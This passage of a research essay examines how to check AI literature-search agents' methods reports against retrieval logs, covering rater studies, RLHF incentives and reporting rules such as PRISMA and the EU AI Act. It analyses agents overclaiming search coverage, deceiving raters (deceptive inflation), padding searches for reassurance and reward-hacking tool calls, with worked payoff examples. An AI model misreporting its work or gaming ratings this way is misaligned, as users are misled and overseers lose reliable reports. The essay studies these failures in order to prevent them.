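| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Of the 48 judgements made with each interface, 37 were correct with one and 35 with the other. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was largest among people who had accepted a wrong answer.

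The interface's design may explain part of this. The researchers wrote its labels by hand but based them on the agent's own report, so a requirement that the report wrongly listed as met got a green tick. The ticks presented the agent's report to participants as if it had been checked. An interface that took its ticks from an independent log might do better, but this study did not test one.

Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Few people would do that for an everyday question. Even so, they could not verify everything. One participant could check only individual facts and described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search". Even when a trace is easier to navigate, judging what the search missed still takes specialist knowledge.

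### What to show a rater

If neither the report nor the raw log works well alone, the operator has to decide which parts of the log to show a person. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that this work should begin with a precise purpose, since the purpose determines which mistakes matter most. Someone looking for rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should accept many false alarms, which a person can easily dismiss, to avoid missing a real event. Someone estimating how common a behaviour is must control both false alarms and missed cases. The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts by defining the purpose.

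Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the method on a test in which agents handle airline customers. They began with tasks that almost no agent completed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, a sign that the test might be at fault. Models then read the logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Logs can therefore correct ratings that are too harsh as well as too generous. For example, a literature system that opened only three papers may have tried 20 and found 17 behind a paywall.

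#### Sampling

Rules can check the counts, so people can use their time to check a sample of the other claims. Suppose a rater has to look up by hand whether the system opened each source it cites. In the invented run, the system had not opened 3 of the 12 cited sources. Looking up 4 at random would find at least one of those 3 about 75% of the time. If only one were unopened, the chance of finding it would be 33%.

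If 5% of reports contain a serious overclaim, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it is a poor way to find the worst cases. An operator should therefore add a second sample of reports with warning signs, such as failed requests, very few opened sources or a claim of complete coverage, and analyse it separately.

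#### Showing only the mismatches

Another way to save raters time is to run an automated check and show them only the claims that failed it. This fits the advice in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) that a trace is useful only if it reduces reviewers' work. But raters may then treat the claims that passed as approved.

A lenient checking model can pass more than half of the claims that a person would reject, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed attempt to measure false claims showed. Kirgis and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model can be a useful grader even if it is an unreliable agent. This is plausible for a narrow question but has to be tested each time, so they recommend comparing the model's labels with people's on cases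 that nobody used to write the model's instructions.

A checker can also pass a false claim if it doesn't test what a number refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that unsupported numbers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would accept almost all of them. The invented report's claim of 14 queries would pass such a test because 14 was the number of opened sources.

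A stricter checker can instead fail to certify claims that are traceable. *Beyond fabrication* found that most of the claims its own checker could not certify were of this kind. A display should therefore show "contradicted" and "not verified" as separate results.

Raters should not penalize a system for departing from its plan, because a good search changes direction as results arrive. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and how far they departed from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the agents' code. Raters should object only if the report describes the original plan as though the system had followed it.

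A sensible first screen would show the methods report, the contradicted claims, and a few totals the report may have left out, such as the number of cited sources never opened and the number of failed requests. It should also include a random sample of claims that passed, so that raters can tell if the checker is too lenient. Each item should link to the original events.

Operators can test such a screen by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for 36 errors inserted into an AI-written paper. One group has the paper and code but may not use AI tools. The other has the paper, the code and AI assistants that can consult the records of the research. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the records with the effect of AI help. Operators can isolate the log's contribution by giving both groups the same AI assistance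 and varying only access to the log.

### What ratings teach a model

Which record raters rely on matters more when their ratings are used to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, software learns to predict their preferences, and the model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when raters see only part of what the model did. A rater fills in the rest with a guess, so a run has a true value and an apparent one:

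```
G(s)     = true value of run s
Gobs(s)  = value the rater expects after seeing part of run s

overestimate   E+(s) = max(0, Gobs(s) − G(s))
underestimate  E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − Gobs(s))
```

Training on the ratings favours behaviour with a high average Gobs, which may have a low average G. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

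- *Deceptive inflation:* the model gets a better rating, and raters overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification:* the model does less valuable work, and raters underestimate it less.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to describe last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser is better informed, but no time is left to discuss what to do next.

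Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must be present if training on such ratings produces behaviour that isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour would not have earned the top rating. The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the rater. The trained behaviour has a higher apparent value than the best behaviour but a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if overestimates rise or underestimates fall, which are the two failures.

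In one of their examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on library. A successful NumPy installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. By default the log mentions only failures, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can also choose to print a long confirmation, which the rater dislikes. Suppose the installation succeeds 90% of the time and printing the confirmation subtracts 1 point.

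The quiet installation is best, with an average value of 4.4 points, but the agent never learns it, however much the rater trusts silence. If the rater believes that silence means success more than 70% of the time, the agent earns most by skipping the installation and letting the rater assume it worked. If the rater is more sceptical, the agent earns most by printing the unwanted confirmation. Changing the rater's attitude only replaces one failure with the other, so the remedy has to change what the rater can see.

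These examples are deliberately tiny, with idealised raters. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, and training that accounted for the raters' limited view reached the best behaviour in three. But the simulation supplied the raters' exact beliefs, which nobody would have in practice. The examples also assume that what the rater sees depends on what happened, not on what the model says about it. A model that writes its own methods report has more control over what raters see, so the incentive to mislead is probably at least as strong.

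### A search with payoffs

Both failures can appear in a literature search. In this invented example, 20 searches would find every relevant study. A complete synthesis is worth 10 points to the user, and one that stops halfway is worth 5. Every 10 searches subtract 1 point. Falsely claiming a complete search does 8 points of harm, because the user acts on the claim.

The operator scores each run by taking the rater's estimate of its value and subtracting the actual cost of the searches. A rater who sees only the report believes it. A rater who sees the log catches the report's false claim but can't tell whether 20 searches were enough. They give the search a 40% chance of being complete, so they expect the synthesis to be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points. If the log instead shows 40 searches, the last 20 of which found nothing new, the rater is convinced that the search is complete.

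| What the system does | Searches | True value | Score from report alone | Score from report and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway and admits it | 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stops halfway and claims a complete search | 10 | 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −4 |
| Completes the search and stops | 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Completes the search, then adds 20 pointless queries | 40 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

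When raters see only the report, they score the false claim highest, although it is the worst option for the user. This is deceptive inflation. When they also see the log, they score the false claim lowest and the pointless queries highest, because the queries reassure them. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 2 points worse off than stopping on time. Showing raters the log is still much better for the user, who gets 6 points instead of losing 4.

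Padding helps only while the rater thinks a 20-search run is less than 60% likely to be complete. A user might also want some of the reassurance that extra searches provide, so a query that finds nothing isn't always wasted.

The problem becomes much worse if the operator directly rewards effort. If the system earned 0.2 points per search, twice the amount deducted for each one, every further search would raise the score and the system would have no reason to stop. Researchers use rewards of this general kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one training method that rewards extra search calls and another that rewards retries.

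*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result in a chemistry agent built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. Each training question came with a list of the correct tool calls. One version of the reward counted how many of these calls the agent made and ignored any others. With this reward, the agent learned to make 18.3 calls per question, while the correct lists averaged 3.15. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance without giving an answer.

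The researchers fixed this by lowering the score for extra calls. Under three versions of the corrected reward, the agent made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. The principle is easier to apply to literature search than the method, because nobody has a list of the correct queries for a review.

### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding busywork

The most direct remedy is to help raters recognise when a short search is adequate. The log can show how many new relevant records each query added. The user and the system can also agree in advance on a stopping rule, such as three differently worded queries in a row that find nothing new. If these measures raised the rater's confidence in the 20-search run from 40% to 80%, its score would rise from 5 to 7, and a padded run would no longer score higher.

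Operators who still want to encourage searching can limit the reward for it. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a small bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, and multiplies it by the score for the answer, so a wrong answer gets no bonus. A right answer gets at most 15% extra. The cap removes the incentive to search endlessly, but an agent that has the right answer after 5 calls could still gain by making another 25. The design separately penalises repetitive runs.

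*SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches, but only when the agent has answered correctly. For questions that need a search, it treats the fewest searches in any correct run as sufficient and penalises any beyond that number. It adds no penalty when it is unclear whether the question needs a search. This rule suits questions with a single known answer. In a review, the agent may have used the fewest searches because it never looked for opposing evidence, so the rule could train a system to be one-sided.

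Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap ratings based on partial information with a smaller number of expensive, complete ones, a remedy that doesn't involve counting searches. In the payoff example, suppose raters normally see only the report, but a specialist with the log fully checks a random share of runs and scores them at their true value. The false claim then earns 9 points when nobody checks it and −4 when the specialist does. Its average falls below the 8 points for an honest, complete search once the specialist checks more than 1 run in 13. If the specialist caught only half of the false claims, they would have to check more than 15% of runs. Neither figure applies to a real system, but the calculation shows that full checks can be fairly rare if they are random and their scores count. The model must also be unable to tell which runs the specialist will check.

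Telling raters to be more suspicious can backfire. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent should skip an installation because it is too likely to fail to be worth trying. But if the agent skips it, a suspicious rater sees no log entry and wonders whether the agent has hidden a failure, so the agent gets a higher rating by attempting the installation and failing openly. A literature system would likewise learn to keep searching just to look thorough if raters were always suspicious when it honestly reported stopping. Raters should give credit for an admitted gap, especially when the log confirms that a database outage made a complete search impossible.

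A model that loses points only for contradicted claims may also learn to write vague ones, such as "We searched the major databases extensively." A form with fixed fields, each of which accepts "unknown", would prevent this. The checker should also allow reasonable rounding, so that a report of "about 130 records" passes when the log has 131. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward that required the agent to repeat numbers exactly, and found that only 57% of its numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. The reward added noise to the training.

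Operators should keep some checks out of training. Once a model has trained against a checker, a high score may mean only that it has learned what that checker accepts. To test whether the methods reports have become more accurate, people with the full log would rate the reports for a separate set of questions never used in training.

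## What reporting guidelines and laws require

Authors who want to publish an AI-assisted review must satisfy a journal, and journals mostly rely on reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should tell its readers. Nearly all of these guidelines require a narrative of the methods, but none of those discussed here requires anyone to check it against a retrieval log. Operators can keep a log and make that check voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires logs, but probably not from most literature tools.

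### PRISMA 2020

PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, has 27 items and a flow diagram. Under item 16a, authors describe the results of their search and selection, from the number of records found to the number of studies included. Under item 16b, they cite excluded studies that might appear to meet the inclusion criteria and explain why they excluded them.

Authors also fill in a column for where the paper covers each item. *Methods for generating and evaluating synthetic longitudinal patient data* (2023), a systematic review, reprints its completed checklist, where the entry for the characteristics of the included studies is "Section 3.2". An editor can use this column to confirm that the paper has a passage on the subject, but not that the passage is true. Cruz et al. (2026), in *PARIS*, call their AI review system "PRISMA-guided" because compliance applies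 to reports rather than tools.

The invented methods report would do quite well on item 16a, because it gives a number for each stage, from 212 records to 12 studies, although two of its four numbers are false. Item 16b would be harder to satisfy, because the model would have to name the 26 studies it claims to have excluded after reading them. It opened only 5 sources that it didn't cite, so the other 21 would have to be studies it had seen only as snippets, or studies that don't exist. Readers can look up named studies, so without a log, item 16b is probably the most useful part of PRISMA for catching an overclaim.

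When people did the searching, there were good reasons to rely on the authors' account. Review teams save their search strategies and often their screening decisions, but nobody can easily record every page a person opens. The authors had also done the work themselves and could answer for it. But software can easily keep a full record of an automated search, and an author who pastes in a model's methods report is vouching for a search that no person watched. It seems reasonable to require more evidence for such a search than for one done by hand.

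### PRISMA-LLM

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, September 2026) proposed a 16-item checklist for AI-assisted reviews, for use alongside PRISMA 2020. The checklist is based partly on 888 papers about automating literature reviews, published up to June 2025. Among papers since 2023, 38.0% of those that used software products reported no evaluation of how well the automation worked, compared with 9.3% of those that used language models and 13.6% of those that used older machine-learning methods.

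The difference was larger when Zabaleta and Lin grouped papers by the complexity of the automation. Of the papers that used only a software product, 44.4% reported no evaluation, compared with 13.4% of those that simply prompted a language model. Every paper in the most complex group, which includes agents, reported an evaluation. Zabaleta and Lin caution that people who build a complex system are often writing about that system, while people who use a product are often writing about something else. A product's evaluation may also appear in another publication.

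These percentages show how often papers omit an evaluation, but measuring how often papers misdescribe a search would require logs. Even finding the evaluations took human work. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) describe how they assembled the collection and report that the best of 22 open-weight models recovered only 30% of the evaluation evidence that researchers had marked in the papers.

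PRISMA-LLM has five levels of disclosure, and each adds to the one before:

| Level | Workflow | Examples of what authors add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off-the-shelf software | Version, settings, role in the review, validation status |
| 2 | Language model with prompts only | Model, prompts, number of repetitions |
| 3 | Structured workflow | Worked examples, scoring rules, chains of prompts, voting |
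| 4 | Retrieval, an adapted model or a single agent | Sources searched, agent actions, handling of failures |
| 5 | Several agents | Roles, handoffs, stopping, cross-agent audit logs |

The levels describe a tool's complexity rather than its risk, so a simple tool that rejects studies without supervision may need more testing than a complex one that only drafts text for people to check.

A research agent seems to belong at level 4, or at level 5 if it uses subagents. But level 1 covers any product that the author uses without custom engineering, including commercial deep research products. An author who typed a question into such a product could choose level 1 and report neither agent actions nor audit logs. Zabaleta and Lin could close this gap by basing the level on what the product does, regardless of how little work the author put into using it.

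Some items on the PRISMA-LLM checklist would expose problems that logs revealed in earlier sections. Authors who follow it describe in their report where the software cut off documents, how many records AI and people each processed, and any important configurations that failed. They also share audit logs, prompts, code and raw outputs "when legally and ethically possible".

The PRISMA-LLM checklist doesn't specify who must write the audit log, so a list of steps written by the model might qualify. It also doesn't require anyone to test whether the log is complete or matches the paper. Zabaleta and Lin aim to make workflows visible enough for readers to audit, not to certify them. They describe PRISMA-LLM as a proposal, not an official PRISMA extension, and say it has not yet gone through a formal consensus process or user testing.

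### PRISMA-trAIce and RAISE

PRISMA-trAIce is an earlier proposal for the same purpose. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* by adapting items from guidelines for other kinds of AI research, such as clinical trials. It requires authors to name each tool and its version, give the full prompts or describe them in detail, describe the tool's inputs and outputs, and report what proportion of the outputs people checked. An author who ran an unsupervised search would therefore have to report that nobody checked the outputs.

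The PRISMA-trAIce flow diagram separates studies that AI excluded from those that people excluded, so readers of the invented review would learn that a model had made every exclusion. The checklist requires a narrative, including a description of the authors' own checks, but it doesn't require an external log, so the numbers in the diagram could still come from the model's own account.

Despite its name, PRISMA-trAIce is not an official PRISMA extension either. Moher, Page and colleagues wrote in *PRISMA-trAIce* (August 2026) that, as members of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees PRISMA, they do not endorse the checklist. They object that its developers didn't follow the Executive's process and gave very little information about how they chose the items. They also argue that using the PRISMA name signals a rigour the checklist has not earned.

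Holst and colleagues had acknowledged that they held no formal consensus exercise. They argued that AI changes so fast that a guideline could be outdated by the time a consensus process finished, and that unreported use of AI was the more urgent danger. Both sides have a point, but the lack of endorsement matters because an editor can't easily insist on a checklist that PRISMA's own overseers reject. The objection about the name may also apply to PRISMA-LLM, which appeared a few weeks after the letter. The Executive agrees that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools, and in August it was leading development of an official version.

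The RAISE guidance (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis) has more institutional support. Its three papers cover recommendations for each role, how to build and evaluate AI tools, and how to choose and use them (Thomas and Hair, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*). The team published the first version in September 2024 and the second in the summer of 2025. UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)* dates the third version to 13 March 2026.

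Four major organisations that produce or publish evidence syntheses have adopted RAISE as the basis of their AI policy: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) uses version 2.1 of RAISE to set out what authors should do. Authors remain responsible for the whole synthesis. They should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible, and report the tool, version, date, purpose, limitations and any financial interest in the tool. They should also justify using it, for example by citing evaluations of its performance.

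In their position statement, Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to publish inputs, outputs, data and code "wherever possible and practical". This could include a retrieval log, but the statement doesn't mention one. The disclosure template that Thomas and Hair present goes slightly further than the one in the position statement, because authors also describe any steps they took to review, verify or override the AI's outputs.

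RAISE therefore relies mainly on evidence that the tool works and on human oversight. Both are valuable, but neither replaces a record of the particular search. A tool that performed well in an evaluation can still misreport a search, and a person who checks only the citations will not notice what it missed. RAISE also urges developers to publish their tools' evaluations and limitations. But an author can supply a log only if the product exports one, and the position statement does not call on developers to add this feature.

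### Whether anyone requires a log for publication

None of the guidelines or policies above requires an external retrieval log for publication. The four review organisations' joint policy does not require one, but an individual journal or conference may. Luo and colleagues have recommended that venues require logs for AI-generated research.

Some of the same organisations restrict automation directly. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a position statement from a Cochrane methods group, tells authors not to fully automate a rapid review or any of its methodological steps. This rules out a system that searches for and selects studies without human involvement, however good its log is. A log would still help people overseeing a partly automated review, who need to know what the system did before they can correct it.

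*ARISMA*, which Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour published in August 2026, is the proposal whose wording comes closest to a logging requirement. It includes a reporting checklist and a model for governance and provenance. Cruz et al. quote its description of AI as an "inspected, benchmarked, logged, and reversible assistant rather than an autonomous reviewer". As with PRISMA-LLM, authors would be obliged to follow it only if a journal adopted it.

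### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on sale and monitoring its operation. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

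Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These requirements are closer to a retrieval log than anything in PRISMA 2020. A review journal could similarly require the time, database, query and results of each search, and the name of whoever checked the results.

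Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must keep the logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, lists the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Six months would be too short for most reviews.

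These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery as examples of Annex I products.

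A general tool for finding and summarising research would normally fall into neither group, so the logging duties would not apply, but its intended purpose could change that. Annex III also covers systems that help judges research facts and law, which could include a tool that searches case law and writes a synthesis for a court. Annex I might cover medical device software that summarises studies to recommend treatment for a particular patient. Providers of such tools should get legal advice instead of relying on the label "literature search".

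Even where the Act applies, it doesn't address inaccurate methods reports. Authorities can request the logs, but Articles 12 and 19 don't give readers a right to see them or require anyone to compare them with the system's own description of its work.

### A model submission package

A journal that wanted both accounts of a search could ask for the four items below. They combine the rules above with the methods in earlier sections and are not an existing standard.

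| Item | Contents | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Methods report | Databases, queries, counts, exclusions, failures, the AI system's role and the people who checked it | PRISMA 2020, with the AI details from PRISMA-LLM or RAISE |
| Retrieval log, or a hash of it | All events from every agent, with the full log in a restricted store if the authors can't publish it | PRISMA-LLM's request for audit logs |
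| Claims table | Each claim in the methods report, with the log entries that support it | PRISMA's column for where the paper covers each item |
| Statement of what was not recorded | Gaps in the log, missing texts and questions that no log could settle | PRISMA-LLM's request to report limits on sharing data |

The claims table is a small change to a familiar form. PRISMA authors already write "Section 3.2" beside an item to show where the paper covers it. Here they would also write the numbers of the log entries that show the work took place. For the corrected report in the invented example, part of the table might look like this:

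| Claim | Log entries | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| We sent 3 queries to PubMed | 1, 4, 9 | One query in each call |
| We received text from 14 of 17 pages | All 17 page requests | Requests 7, 12 and 24 failed |
| At least one text was incomplete | 23 | Cut off partway through "Methods" |
| We excluded one trial because it had only 18 participants | 15 | The log shows that the text arrived, not why the system excluded the trial |

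A program could fill in most of the second column, and the authors would then check it. The log can't confirm the reason in the last row, but the row belongs in the table because readers should know which claims rest only on the model's account.

The statement of what was not recorded could be short:

> The log covers the lead agent and all subagents. We saved the text of every page the system opened, but not the model's input when it wrote the synthesis. We therefore cannot show which texts it still had in context. The system recorded no decision on the 117 search results it did not open. Copyright prevents us from publishing the saved articles, but the journal's checker can request them.

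If a commercial product provides no log, the authors should say so here and not offer its activity display as a substitute. A journal might accept a missing log for a background article but not for a review that will guide treatment.

Collecting these files would achieve little unless someone examined them. A journal could use the automated checks and random sampling described earlier, although this would take staff time. Authors could still submit a false log, so a journal that suspects fabrication would need an independent record as well as the hash.

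A journal would also want to stop authors from submitting only their most convenient run. Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to settle and report their use of AI when they write the review's protocol, the plan they make before starting. Authors could promise in the protocol to log every run on the review question, and the package could then list them all, including unused ones.
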